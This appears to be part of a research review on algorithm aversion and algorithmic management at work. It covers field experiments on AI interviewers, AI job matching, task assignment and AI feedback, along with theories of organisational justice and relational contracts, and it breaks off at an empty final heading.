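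Weitzner doesn't test any of this, but he cites an experiment by Shaffer and colleagues (2013) in which patients gave lower ratings to doctors who used computerised recommendations. That supports his assumption that relying on an algorithm can damage a reputation. He also cites evidence that most judges do worse than an algorithm when they override it, but accepts that some of them may just be making mistakes. An overconfident manager, for example, would override too often even with no concern for reputation.

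Concern for their careers can also lead people to follow an algorithm. Sunstein and Gaffe point out that a cautious junior employee may follow the software because it is safer than defending his own analysis, and because he can blame the software if things go wrong. Weitzner's argument applies best to important decisions that a worker makes rarely. If he makes hundreds of decisions a month, his boss can soon judge him by his record.

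One solution would be to hide the algorithm's prediction from the boss, so she could not see when a worker had contradicted it. Weitzner doubts this is practical, because the algorithm's developers need to see its output. The firm would also learn less about which workers are skilled.

People also override algorithms for reasons other than reputation. Sunstein and Gaffe describe a study in which ride-hailing drivers were less likely to follow an algorithm's advice on where to go when it conflicted with their experience. The algorithm was designed to make good use of all the drivers together, so drivers who ignored it may have been protecting their own income. In another study they cite, experienced IT support staff departed from an algorithm's recommendation when they foresaw damage elsewhere in the company's systems.

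### Mistakes and reasons

Sunstein and Gaffe consider aversion to algorithms reasonable when an algorithm lacks local knowledge or when people care about something besides accuracy, but harmful when the aversion comes from bias or missing information. The causes above do not all fit clearly into one of these two groups.

In Dietvorst's experiments, people were wrong to judge a model's errors more harshly than a person's. Those who had watched the model do better than a person lost money, on average, by betting against it. There is still some sense in learning more from a fixed rule's error than from a person's, since the rule will repeat it.

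Whether it is a mistake to prefer a riskier forecaster depends on how the loss changes with the size of the error. If every extra unit of unsold stock costs the retailer the same amount, it should choose the forecaster with the lower average error. If a delivery 10 units short loses the same contract as one 25 units short, an erratic forecaster who is often exactly right may be the better choice.

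The belief that an algorithm misses something about a person may be true or false, and it can be checked. The deputy whose shop flooded was right that something had been missed. But a manager won't necessarily fill a gap in the data well. In the hiring studies that Kuncel and colleagues reviewed, experts often had more information than the formula and still predicted worse.

The less skilled worker in Weitzner's model overrides the algorithm for the sake of his reputation, not by mistake. He already knows that the algorithm is more accurate than he is, so showing him its record would change nothing. To prevent these overrides, the firm would have to change how it judges him.

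Sunstein and Gaffe suggest that strong evidence of better performance could reduce resistance based on moral objections. It might, but someone who accepts algorithmic bail decisions because they prevent crimes may still think that a person should make them. The benefit outweighs the objection without showing that it is wrong. Many people in *In Praise of Computation* did not change their minds after learning about the algorithm. They may have been stubborn, or they may have objected to something that the information did not address.

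An employee may prefer a less accurate manager to a more accurate model because she wants to explain her case before the firm decides, or to hold someone responsible afterwards. She would fit the usual definition of algorithm aversion even if she knew the model was more accurate.

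## How do job applicants and employees react to algorithmic decisions?

Most of the evidence on algorithm aversion comes from people who imagine a decision or complete a short task for a bonus. Job applicants and employees have more at stake and often fewer alternatives. Field experiments have tested how some of them behave when software interviews them, matches them to jobs, assigns their tasks or comments on their work. Warehouse workers worked faster when they believed that an algorithm had assigned their tasks. More than half of the applicants for some technology jobs dropped out when they had to talk to a screen that recorded them.

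### Interviews conducted by software

The largest of these experiments took place at PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that hires customer service staff in the Philippines for American and European companies. The jobs were entry-level and paid about $280 to $435 a month. Jabarian and Henkel (2025) report in *Voice AI in Firms* that the firm received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025 and randomly divided the 67,056 eligible ones into three groups. It assigned 13,557 applicants to a human recruiter and 40,103 to an AI voice agent, and let the remaining 13,396 choose between the two.

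The voice agent used a language model to hold a spoken conversation. It followed the same guide as the recruiters and could ask follow-up questions. Each call opened with a statement that the interviewer was an AI and that a human recruiter would review the interview and make the decision. Applicants then took a language and analytical test. Human recruiters decided who got a job offer, whether the AI or a person had done the interview.

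| Share of all applications | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

In relative terms, the AI interviewer raised job offers by 12 percent, job starts by 18 percent and one-month retention by 17 percent. In a survey, 61 percent of the firm's recruiters had predicted that the AI's interviews would be of lower quality, and only 15 percent had predicted more offers.

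The rise in offers shows how recruiters reacted rather than applicants. Half of the AI's interviews covered ten or more of the 14 possible topics, compared with a quarter of the human ones, partly because human interviewers ended more conversations early. Recruiters also scored the AI's interviews slightly higher than their own, though they relied less on the interview score and more on the language test. They do not seem to have hired weaker staff. Among people who accepted an offer, 60 percent of those interviewed by the AI were still in the job after a month, compared with 57 percent of the others. In the newest version of *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the productivity of the people hired did not fall, and attribute the gains to interviews that were more consistent but still responsive to each applicant.

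Applicants who disliked the AI could hang up, turn down the offer or not show up on the first day. Transcripts show that about 5 percent of AI interviews ended because the applicant did not want to speak to an AI, and technical faults disrupted another 7 percent. Applicants accepted 92.1 percent of offers after an AI interview and 93.6 percent after a human one, a difference that could be due to chance. Among those who accepted, a larger share of those interviewed by the AI started work.

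The firm also surveyed applicants. Their willingness to recommend the firm, on a scale from 1 to 10, averaged 8.97 after an AI interview and 8.84 after a human one, which is not a reliable difference. Applicants found the AI less natural to talk to but rated the two kinds of interview as equally fair. About 3 percent reported gender discrimination by the interviewer after an AI interview, compared with 6 percent after a human one. These answers deserve less weight than applicants' behaviour, because only 14 percent of those who received the survey completed it, and people who had hung up on the AI may have been especially unlikely to do so.

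Earlier research was less favourable to automation. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, cites studies in which highly automated interviews differed from others in applicants' perceptions of control, human presence and fairness, and in their acceptance of the process. Some of those studies examined whether two-way communication might explain the differences. The Philippine voice agent could hold a two-way conversation, so its results may not apply to software that only asks questions.

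### What the choice of interviewer reveals

Of the applicants who could choose, 78 percent picked the AI. The share was 82 percent among those who applied remotely and 69 percent among those who walked into a recruitment office.

Convenience probably explains some of this. The AI could interview applicants whenever they liked, including straight after they received the invitation, whereas a recruiter had to find a free slot. The firm's procedure may also have led more applicants to choose the AI. If a remote applicant did not choose in time, the AI phoned, explained how it worked and asked which interviewer the applicant wanted. Some of these applicants may well have chosen the AI so they could do the interview right away. Even among surveyed applicants who expected AI to affect them badly at work, 65 percent chose it.

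Applicants who chose the AI did worse on the tests than those who chose a human, averaging 3.14 compared with 3.37 out of 6 for language and 47.5 compared with 49.8 out of 100 for analytical skills. The differences are small, but a recruiter who knows an applicant's choice can learn something from it.

Suppose that 100 strong and 100 weak applicants apply, and that 70 of the strong ones and 85 of the weak ones choose the AI. If a recruiter knows only the choice, the chance that someone who chose the AI is strong is

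70 / (70 + 85) ≈ 45 percent.

For someone who chose a human, it is 30 / (30 + 15), or about 67 percent. An applicant who picked the AI because it could call that evening looks weaker as a result.

Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* summarises a follow-up by Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi, who combined data from 70,000 applicants with a model of how firms and applicants behave. In the model, if the firm ignores applicants' choice of interviewer, it hires more people, including more poor matches, so workers gain and the firm loses. If the firm takes the choice into account and applicants don't realise it, the firm and the strongest applicants gain at the expense of the weakest. When both sides know the choice is informative, the weakest applicants still do worse than if the firm had assigned interviewers at random.

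These are predictions from a model. In the experiment itself, many recruiters could not have acted on the applicant's choice, because they reviewed remote interviews and could not see whether the applicant had chosen the AI or been assigned it. Recruiters in the offices did know, because they had asked the applicant themselves. A firm that offers the choice as a courtesy could hide it from whoever makes the decision, but this would lead to a few more poor matches.

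### The missing conversation and the algorithmic judge

Many firms use a cheaper kind of automation, the asynchronous interview, in which an applicant reads questions on a screen and records answers without a live interviewer. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, tested it on 3,296 people who had applied for real jobs in the United States as programmers, web designers and content creators.

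Every applicant received an email saying they had passed the first stage. The researchers asked a random group of 667 only to click a link confirming they were still interested, and 85 percent did. They invited another 94 to a live interview on Zoom, and 68 percent took part. They invited the remaining 2,535 to a recorded interview, and 40 percent completed it.

The invitations to recorded interviews also varied in two ways. Some asked for video and others for audio only, and some announced that AI would assess the answers while others announced that the hiring team would. After an adjustment for the job in question, these were the approximate completion rates:

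| | Human assessment | AI assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Audio recording | 44% | 42% |
| Video recording | 39% | 36% |

Overall, AI assessment lowered completion by 3 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.17). Asking for video instead of audio lowered completion by 6 points, and replacing the live interview with a recorded one lowered it by 28.

A firm that automates its interviews often removes the live interviewer and adds an algorithmic judge at the same time, so if half its applicants then drop out, it cannot tell which change caused this. Here, removing the live interviewer mattered far more than adding the algorithmic judge. The judge's estimated effect was a loss of 3 points, and the data are compatible with anything from no effect to a loss of about 7 points. Even 7 points would be only a quarter of the gap between live and recorded interviews.

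The live group had only 94 people, so its true completion rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 77 percent, though even 58 is well above 40. The 85 percent is a poor benchmark for either kind of interview, because those applicants only had to click a link. The live interview offered little conversation, since the interviewer read out the same five questions as the recorded interview and had instructions not to depart from them. But applicants decided whether to attend before they could discover this, so they were reacting to the interview they expected.

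Recorded interviews can put off serious, suitable applicants. Among applicants whose CVs scored in the top quarter, 89 percent confirmed their interest when they only had to click a link, 70 percent attended a live interview and 40 percent completed a recorded one. Women were as likely as men to click the link but 5 percentage points less likely to complete a recorded interview.

To find out why people dropped out, Avery and colleagues showed 606 people with suitable skills one of the job advertisements and an invitation to either a live or a recorded video interview. Those invited to a recorded interview were less likely to say they would complete it. They rated it as less fair (6.6 out of 10, compared with 7.8 for a live interview) and believed that the firm had invited a larger share of applicants (35 percent, compared with 21 percent). They did not expect the interview to take more time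 and effort or the job to pay less. Once the researchers took such beliefs into account, the type of interview no longer reliably affected people's intentions.

The second belief gives people a reason to drop out that has nothing to do with disliking software. Avery and colleagues assume that an applicant completes an interview if

chance of success × value of the job − cost of the interview ≥ value of the alternatives.

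Judging by their answers, participants expected about 99 rivals to complete the live interview and 165 to complete the recorded one. Suppose there is one vacancy, everyone who completes the interview has about the same chance, and the job is worth $20,000 to a web designer. The live interview is worth about $202 to her and the recorded one about $121. If she values the time and stress of either interview at $150, and has nothing better to do with the time, she will attend the live one and skip the recorded one.

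In one experiment, people rated their likelihood of completing an interview, on a scale from 0 to 10, at 8.5 when told that the firm had invited 3 percent of applicants and at 6.5 when told that it had invited 75 percent. The effect was similar for live and recorded interviews. A firm could therefore win back some applicants by inviting fewer people and telling them so, without changing who or what judges the answers. It would still have to address the feeling that recorded interviews are unfair.

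The American and Philippine experiments are not directly comparable. Programmers in the United States have different alternatives from call-centre applicants in Manila, and answering a phone call takes less resolve than opening a link and performing for a camera. But neither experiment found many people who refused to continue just because AI was involved. The Philippine applicants had an interviewer that responded to them and a human who judged them. Nobody in either experiment had a live conversation with an AI that would also decide whether to hire them.

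### Job advertisements matched by AI

Software can affect applicants' behaviour before any interview. Bana and Boudreau (2023), in *Behavioral Responses to Algorithmic Matching*, worked with an American university's platform for paid student projects. They emailed 4,534 students to recommend one of eight jobs. Employers had chosen keywords, and the platform had matched these with students' LinkedIn profiles, so the researchers could truthfully credit the recommendation to either the employer or an algorithm. Each email named the employer, an AI matching algorithm or neither as the source.

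About 8 percent of students clicked through to the job. Telling students that an algorithm had picked them reduced clicks by 2.3 percentage points, or 28 percent. Naming the employer as the source made almost no difference compared with naming no source, which suggests that students assumed a person had picked them unless told otherwise. Clicking takes much less commitment than applying, but students who don't click won't go on to apply.

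Bana and Boudreau found that participation fell more, by almost 5 points, among students outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and read this as a sign of algorithm aversion among people who know less about the technology. But the difference between the two groups could have been due to chance. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, which seems to be a newer account of the same experiment, covers 4,562 job seekers and again finds that about a quarter fewer took part when they knew about the AI. It explains the drop mainly by people's expectations about how good the match would be, what information the AI had used and how many others it had contacted. These patterns were strongest among students with a technical background.

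The drop in interest is therefore better established than the reason for it, and the reason affects how long the drop will last. Dislike of a new technology may fade as people get used to it, but someone who ignores an AI's recommendation because she thinks it went to a thousand other people may keep ignoring such recommendations for as long as they really are sent that widely.

### Assigning tasks

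Employees sometimes prefer an algorithm to a person. In *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022) studied a warehouse of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, where workers are given lists of goods to collect from the shelves. For 15 days, a random half of the workers received their lists from a machine that appeared to use an algorithm, and the other half received theirs from a person.

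According to *Startling Productivity Leap*, UCLA Anderson Review's summary of the research, an algorithm set the lists for both groups, and the lists were equally difficult. Workers in one group scanned a bar code to get a list of about 20 items, while a manager handed the list to workers in the other. Both arrangements were new to the pickers, who had previously taken a printed list from a pile on a table.

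The workers who thought an algorithm had assigned their lists rated the process about one standard deviation fairer than the other group did. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random worker from the first group would give a higher fairness rating than a random worker from the second about three times in four. The first group also picked between 15.6 and 17.9 percent more efficiently, depending on whether the calculation adjusted for factors such as workers' characteristics and the time of day. The effect lasted beyond the first day.

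The estimate looks precise, but it comes from only 50 workers. A second experiment with other warehouse workers gave similar results, and Americans who only imagined being pickers also considered the algorithm fairer.

Since the lists did not differ, workers must have been responding to their beliefs about the source. UCLA Anderson Review reports that the productivity gains were largest among workers who cared most about fairness. A worker who gets a long list from a manager may wonder whether someone else got a shorter one as a favour, but he has less reason to suspect this if the list comes from a machine. An algorithm would not necessarily have the same advantage over a manager whom everyone trusted. Dividing work equally does not always raise output either, as a Peruvian experiment on assigning cases found where workers differed greatly in what they could handle.

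Pickers also have little reason to want personal treatment from whoever hands out the lists, because they are paid by the hour, the lists are much alike, and a worker who gets a bad list will soon get a new one. The same might be true of the retailer's shelf staff, but it is not true of a deputy who wants to be a shop manager and sees one promotion list a year.

### Feedback on performance

An algorithm affects people more personally when it comments on their work than when it gives them a list. In *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*, Tong, Jia and colleagues (2021) studied a large financial company in Asia whose call-centre staff phoned borrowers who had fallen behind on repayments. Each day the quality control department emailed staff transcripts of their calls, with mistakes highlighted and better wording suggested. For a month, the company randomly varied whether an algorithm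 or a person produced this feedback for 265 new employees. It also randomly varied which of the two the email named as the source, so about half of the employees were told the wrong one.

These were the average daily repayments that employees collected, in local currency:

| | Email named a manager | Email named the AI |
|---|---|---|
| A manager wrote the feedback | 10,489 | 9,994 |
| The AI wrote the feedback | 11,882 | 11,212 |

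Employees who received the AI's feedback collected 12.9 percent more than those who did not. Employees who believed that the feedback came from the AI collected 5.4 percent less than those who did not. The actual source of the feedback had a similar effect whatever employees believed, and their belief had a similar effect whatever the actual source.

When employees knew who wrote their feedback, switching from a manager to AI raised collections by 6.9 percent, from 10,489 to 11,212. The gain would have been 13.3 percent if employees had believed that a manager was still writing the emails. Disclosure therefore removed about half of the gain, which gives firms a motive to conceal their use of AI.

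The AI's feedback identified about 24 mistakes per email, compared with about 11 in the managers' feedback, and offered more suggestions for each mistake. The company limited the AI to five calls per employee per day, the same number a manager assessed, so the difference did not come from a larger sample. But employees used the advice less when they thought it came from software. Among those who received the AI's feedback, employees who thought it came from a manager stopped making about 18 of their first-week mistakes by the fourth week, compared with 14 for those who knew it came from the AI.

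In a survey afterwards, employees who believed that the AI had written their feedback trusted its quality less and worried more about losing their jobs to AI. The lower trust fits the warning in Lee's (2018) *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* that people's perceptions of algorithms can affect whether they adopt them, regardless of how well the algorithms perform. Tong and colleagues are too quick to call the fear of replacement a bias as well. They reason that the company was using the AI to help employees rather than replace them, but they also acknowledge that a quarter of call-centre operators were considering AI systems that would replace staff. An employee three months into the job could not be sure what her employer would do next, and she had just seen software take over part of a manager's work.

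The disclosure effect appeared among employees with up to about three months at the company, but the researchers could not detect it among those with four months or more. They suggest that established employees have contacts who protect them, and recommend that firms use AI to give feedback to veterans and managers to give it to newcomers. But all 265 employees were on probation, and the longest-serving had been there for seven months, so the study does not show whether someone with ten years at the company would be more or less troubled.

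This experiment and the one at Alibaba both changed what employees believed about the source of their feedback or task lists while keeping the work the same, but the effects went in opposite directions. The two workplaces differed in too many ways to isolate the reason. One plausible reason is that a machine that spots every mistake in a newcomer's calls might hurt the newcomer's prospects, a risk that an impartial list doesn't pose to a picker. The newcomers also had to trust the feedback and learn from it to benefit, while the pickers only had to follow the list.

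### Pay, and workers who don't protest

Evidence on pay is more limited. In one experiment, 382 participants worked under a manager in a customised version of the video game Minecraft. They repeatedly tried to make an iron pickaxe within ten minutes, and after each attempt the manager evaluated the result and set a wage. Participants then reported how fair this was and how motivated they felt. An AI manager that cut wages by 40 percent did not lower participants' motivation, but a harsher AI manager did.

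Staff may accept low pay from an algorithm for a while, but an employer could not conclude from this that the pay was fair. If a human manager pays two people different amounts for the same work, the lower-paid one has a grievance whether or not he is discouraged. He may not know what the other earned. If software sets the pay, he may also assume that it has no reason to treat him badly, and so look for the fault in his own work.

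Treatment and reaction also diverged in the Alibaba experiment, where both groups of pickers received lists under the same rule but one group found the process much fairer. If perceived fairness can rise that far while treatment stays the same, it can also stay high while treatment gets worse. A retailer that replaced its regional managers with a ranking therefore could not conclude from a lack of complaints that it was treating staff fairly. It would have to compare what similar employees received and check the ranking's criteria.

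People can also react without complaining. The applicants who skipped the recorded interviews did not write to the company, which would have seen only a smaller pool of candidates. Without a comparison group, it could have blamed a tight labour market. Employees are less free to leave. Someone who needs the wage and has no other offer may keep working at the same speed under a system she considers unjust, and an experiment that measures only speed will not detect her objection.

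Workers' silence about an algorithm may be a sign that they distrust it. Research on gig workers, who take individual jobs through an online platform, found that those who see the algorithm as fair are more willing to speak up about their work. The research included interviews with 22 workers about how they judge the algorithm's fairness and how that affects whether they raise concerns. Workers who distrust the system may stay quiet because they expect nothing to come of a complaint.

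### What short experiments miss

The pickers' experiment lasted 15 days and the feedback experiment lasted a month. Jabarian and Henkel followed new employees for their first month at work, but these employees had interacted with the AI only once. These studies don't show how people feel after two years under an algorithm that assigns their tasks, times them and rates their work.

Field experiments also usually change one thing at a time, which makes their results easy to interpret. In a warehouse, however, the software that issues picking lists may also track where each worker goes and how long each item takes. The Alibaba researchers could measure pickers' speed from the records of their lists, but they tested only how workers responded to the source of the list. A picker who welcomes an impartial list may object when the same system times her breaks. Most research on algorithmic management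 has looked at platforms such as Uber and Upwork, and researchers who study warehouses point out that they know less about workplaces that combine physical tracking with digital surveillance.

Co-workers are often missing from the experiments as well. The financial company forbade its employees to discuss their feedback or results. This kept them from discovering that some had received false information, but also from comparing grievances. In an ordinary office, someone who receives 24 corrections in a morning would show them to a colleague. That could calm her down, if everyone else has 24 too, or it could start a campaign against the software, and an experiment that keeps employees apart cannot show which would happen.

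### Dismissal

Losing a job is probably the most serious consequence an algorithm can have at work, and the experiments above provide almost no evidence about it. At the financial company, the human resources department controlled promotion, demotion and dismissal, and the managers who wrote feedback had no say in these decisions. In the Philippines, some new employees lost their jobs within a month, mainly for absence or for failing performance checks, but the AI voice agent had only interviewed them and played no part in their dismissal.

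Extrapolating from the other decisions to dismissal would be risky. The pickers liked an impartial system when the worst it could do was give them a tiring list. Applicants tolerated an AI interviewer when they knew that a person would decide. The newcomers' fear of replacement is the closest evidence, since it shows that even an algorithm that cannot dismiss anyone can make people worry about their jobs, and that they work less well when they worry.

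Studies of dismissal would also need different measurements, because people who have lost their jobs cannot slow down at work or turn down an offer from the firm. Researchers would have to track whether they appeal, bring a legal claim or warn others against the firm. They would also have to study the colleagues who stay, who may wonder what the software has recorded about them.

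## Why does personal treatment matter in organisations?

A firm can promote the right person and still lose money because of how it tells the other candidates. Suppose the retailer's ranking correctly identifies the better of two deputies, and the other learns the result from an automated message that gives no reasons. She keeps doing her job, but she stops coaching new staff and covering for ill colleagues at short notice, neither of which her contract required. If the better manager earns the firm an extra £4,000 a year and her help was worth £5,000 a year, the firm loses more from the way it told her than it gains from the ranking.

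### Three kinds of justice

Organisational psychologists use "justice" to mean fairness as employees perceive it. *Justice at the Millennium* (Colquitt, Conlon and colleagues, 2001) traces how researchers came to distinguish several kinds of justice.

Distributive justice is the perceived fairness of an outcome. In the 1960s J. Stacy Adams proposed that people judge it by comparing two ratios:

own reward / own contribution, and another person's reward / that person's contribution.

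A deputy who gets a £1,000 bonus for 50 extra shifts will feel underpaid next to one who gets £1,000 for 25, even if £1,000 is more than she expected.

Procedural justice is the perceived fairness of how a decision is made. Thibaut and Walker (1975) studied legal disputes and found that people would give up control over the verdict as long as they could present their case. Leventhal later listed six things people expect of a fair procedure: consistency, freedom from bias, accurate information, a way to correct mistakes, ethical standards, and attention to the views of those affected. A promotion model does well on consistency, but it does badly on correcting mistakes if nobody can record that a flood closed a shop.

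Interactional justice, which Bies and Moag introduced in 1986, concerns how people are treated during a procedure. Many researchers now split it into interpersonal justice, meaning politeness and respect, and informational justice, meaning truthful and adequate explanations.

Colquitt, Scott and colleagues (2013), in *Justice at the Millennium, a Decade Later*, pooled 493 samples to see how these perceptions relate to what employees think and do. The table gives the average correlations. "Voluntary help" means doing useful things the job does not strictly require, and "harmful behaviour" includes theft, sabotage and absence.

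| Perceived fairness | Trust in supervisor | Voluntary help | Task performance | Harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributive | .40 | .17 | .19 | −.22 |
| Procedural | .56 | .23 | .19 | −.23 |
| Interpersonal | .51 | .32 | .13 | −.20 |
| Informational | .54 | .30 | .13 | −.23 |

Respect and explanation are more strongly linked to employees' voluntary help than fair outcomes are, but only weakly linked to how well employees do their set tasks. A retailer that tracks sales per employee could therefore treat staff badly for some time before any effect appeared in its figures.

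The evidence on quitting is more mixed. In the 2001 review, Colquitt and colleagues found that withdrawal from the job, which includes quitting, correlated −.41 with distributive justice, −.36 with procedural justice and −.21 with informational justice, but only −.02 with interpersonal justice. QIC-WD's *Organizational Justice*, a research summary from an American centre on the child welfare workforce, reports that perceived fairness is moderately related to intending to quit but only modestly related to actually quitting. Politeness may matter mainly when there is bad news to soften. If so, an average over all employees would hide most of its effect.

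Correlations also don't show what causes what. Managers may be kinder to good employees, and someone who already trusts her manager will probably rate his explanations more generously. An experiment is needed to find out whether better treatment changes what people do.

### Two ways to announce a pay cut

Greenberg (1990), in *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity*, studied an American manufacturer that had lost two large contracts and decided to cut pay by 15 percent for ten weeks at two of its plants instead of laying anyone off. A third plant did not make the affected parts, so its workers' pay stayed the same.

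At the first plant, the company president spoke to the workers for about 90 minutes. He showed charts of the firm's cash flow, said that the pay cut applied to everyone including himself, and promised that it would last no more than ten weeks. He said several times how much he regretted it and spent about an hour answering questions. At the second plant, a vice president took 15 minutes. He mentioned the lost contracts, offered no apology, and said he could take one or two questions before catching a plane. Greenberg chose at random which plant got which meeting.

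Each week, headquarters staff who did not know the hypothesis counted the tools and supplies missing without a legitimate reason. The three plants had similar losses before the pay cut. During the cut, losses averaged 8.9 percent of inventory at the plant given the poor explanation, 5.7 percent at the plant given the careful one and 3.7 percent at the plant where pay had not changed. Extra theft, measured against the plant with unchanged pay, was about 60 percent lower with the careful explanation (2.0 percentage points, compared with 5.2). The differences disappeared when normal pay returned.

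Twelve of the 52 workers still at the poorly informed plant resigned during those ten weeks, compared with one at the other two plants together. Workers there also came to see their pay as much less fair. Those who had heard the president lost the same share of their wages but hardly changed their view.

Each treatment was used at only one plant, so some other difference between the plants could have caused part of this. Greenberg also points out that the two meetings differed in several ways, so nobody can tell how much was due to the charts, the regret or the speaker's rank. The experiment supports careful treatment, but both speakers were human, so it doesn't show whether that treatment has to come from a person. A firm that replaced the vice president's curt speech with an equally curt automated message might have lost no more.

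### Why firms depend on goodwill

Economists also approach personal treatment through the employment contract. A contract can state hours and wages, but it cannot list everything a good shop manager will do when a freezer fails or a trainee bursts into tears. The firm therefore relies on people doing more than it could force them to do.

In *Labor Contracts as Partial Gift Exchange* (1982), George Akerlof used an earlier study of young women who recorded customers' payments at a utility company. The firm required 300 entries an hour, and the women averaged 353, though they earned no more for the additional entries. The firm did not raise the standard for the fast workers or dismiss the slower ones. Akerlof argued that each side was giving the other a gift. The firm offered better terms than it had to, and the women worked harder than they had to. How much the women gave depended on what they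 thought was fair.

For *Why Wages Don't Fall During a Recession* (1999), Truman Bewley interviewed more than 300 people in the north-eastern United States, mostly managers but also union officials and advisers to the unemployed. Managers told him that they avoided cutting pay, although standard theory suggests that firms should do so when plenty of people would do the job for less. They said a cut would damage the morale of everyone who stayed, whereas people they laid off took their resentment with them. They also thought that workers would accept a cut if they believed it was saving jobs, which is what the company president in Greenberg's study tried to show. Interviews record only what managers believe about morale, and they may be wrong, but losses at the two plants Greenberg studied moved as they would have predicted.

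A gift can grow into an understanding that both sides expect to continue. Economists call this a relational contract: a promise that no court could enforce, which each side keeps because the relationship is worth more than what it would gain by breaking its word. Suppose keeping a promise costs the firm b today. The relationship is worth V a year while trust lasts and V₀ a year once it has gone, and the firm discounts the future at a yearly rate r. If it would lose that difference every year from next year on, it gains by keeping the promise when

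b ≤ (V − V₀) / r.

Suppose the regional manager promised a £3,000 bonus to the deputy who ran the clean-up after the flood. If the deputy's goodwill is worth £500 a year to the firm and the discount rate r is 10 percent, breaking the promise would cost the firm £5,000, so it pays the bonus. If the shop will probably close soon, future goodwill counts for less. With r at 25 percent, breaking the promise would cost only £2,000, and the firm is tempted not to pay.

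Better measurement can have the same effect. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994) showed in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* that a formal bonus scheme and informal promises sometimes work best together, but that a good enough formal scheme can make the promises impossible to sustain. If new software lets the retailer buy most of the deputy's effort through a scheme based on recorded results, V₀ rises and losing his trust matters less. If the gap shrinks to £200 a year, the loss at 10 percent is £2,000, and the firm would again rather keep the £3,000. A deputy who sees this coming will not volunteer for the next clean-up, and a scheme based on sales will not get him to do it.

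### Who can give their word?

Without a ranking, the regional manager can promise the deputy that she will remember the clean-up when the next shop comes free. If software then decides the promotion, she cannot keep that promise. Her staff will realise this after one or two disappointments, and they will trust her less on everything else too.

Software can make some promises more reliable. If a firm publishes a rule that late shifts count for a tenth of an employee's score, the rule doesn't depend on a manager's memory and still applies after she moves to another region. But a rule covers only what the firm anticipated, which may not include an event such as a flood. Employees also can't rely on the rule unless it stays the same. If analysts retrain the model every quarter and the weights change, a deputy who took late shifts for a year to improve his score may find that they no longer count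 for much, even though no one person has broken a promise to him.

Explanations raise a similar difficulty, because a manager can explain a decision only if she knows the reasons for it. The president in Greenberg's study could explain the pay cut because he had worked it out with his accountants. A regional manager who receives a list of scores can only read them out. Like Cappelli's supervisor with the weekend rota, she can apologise but cannot put things right unless head office gives her the authority. Software can also produce an apology, but it does not share the loss, as the president did when he took the 15 percent pay cut himself.

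### Does algorithmic management weaken goodwill?

Granulo and Caprioli (2024), in *Deployment of algorithms in management tasks reduces prosocial motivation*, report five studies with 3,153 participants on whether working under an algorithm makes people less willing to help others. The researchers describe the main studies in TUM School of Management's *The Social Cost of Algorithmic Management* (2024). They began by surveying workers in transport, distribution and logistics. Those under algorithmic management were less inclined to help colleagues, even after the researchers controlled for pay, job satisfaction and similar factors.

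In one experiment, researchers paid about 1,000 gig workers to write advertising slogans for a German van-rental company. An algorithm guided and evaluated a random half of them, and a person did the same for the others. The researchers then asked everyone for advice to help other people write good slogans. Workers under the algorithm gave roughly 20 percent less advice, and it was of lower quality, but their slogans were about as good as the other group's. This fits the pattern in the justice research, where how people were treated affected their voluntary help more than their work on the task itself.

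These gig workers had no long relationship with the van company, so the algorithm cannot have broken any understanding between them. Granulo and Caprioli instead propose that algorithmic management leads people to see others as objects. The effect may be weaker in a shop where people know one another, because the experiment measured a small favour to strangers, and in the survey regular contact with colleagues seemed to protect against the effect.

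In another of their studies, participants read about a workplace where a manager did or did not use an algorithm. Willingness to help fell when the algorithm evaluated performance, but not when it planned schedules. That would help explain why Alibaba's pickers were happy with lists they thought came from a machine, while call-centre staff worked less well when told AI had written their feedback.

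Research on pay itself is scarce. Despite its title, CUHK Business School's *Would you trust AI to decide your pay rise?* describes experiments on promotion and performance reviews. Choi Sungwoo and two colleagues asked nearly 700 people to imagine that either an AI or a human manager was making such a decision about them. Those who imagined the AI felt less committed to the firm and more inclined to leave and to retaliate. The reaction was stronger when participants imagined a firm with a family-like culture, where Choi thinks AI decisions feel like a betrayal. But people who imagine a decision may overestimate how much they would mind it. In the Minecraft experiment, participants stayed motivated when an AI manager actually cut their pay.

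Choi expects the harm to shrink considerably if a human decides and AI only assists. Granulo and Caprioli tested a similar arrangement and found that people were still less willing to help when a manager used an algorithm to evaluate them. The two studies measured different things, but a firm should not assume that putting a manager's name on an algorithm's score will solve the problem.

Other experiments found smaller effects or none. On Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, 504 workers showed no significant difference in performance, motivation, commitment or perceived fairness whether AI or a human managed them. Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, recruited 1,491 American volunteers to write fundraising messages for a charity that fights hunger. Volunteers who cared little about the cause put in 11 to 14 percent less effort when AI evaluated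 their messages. Those strongly committed to it worked just as hard, but few retailers can expect such commitment from people stacking shelves.

A loss of goodwill can also come with gains. *Linking perceived algorithmic management and app-workers' prosocial service behaviors* (2026) describes algorithmic management as supporting workers' sense of competence while undermining their autonomy and sense of connection to others.

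### Managers who treat people badly

The case for personal treatment depends on managers treating people well. Many managers put off difficult conversations or rush them, like the vice president with a plane to catch. Many also have favourites. When the regional manager keeps her promise to the deputy who cleaned up after the flood, he sees loyalty, but a rival who never had the chance to earn such a promise may see favouritism. Both have a point. Any exception for one employee is inconsistent with how the rest are treated, and consistency is on Leventhal's list.

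Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) note in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* that people feel empathy more readily for those close to them than for strangers. In a firm, a manager may give a long explanation to the employees they get on well with and send the others an email. Software has no friendships with staff, and it doesn't tire after repeated conversations.

The president in Greenberg's study spent an hour answering questions at one plant. A chatbot can now hold that conversation too, and could do so with every employee on every shift, provided that employees took its answers at least somewhat seriously.

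### Does AI-written empathy lose its value?

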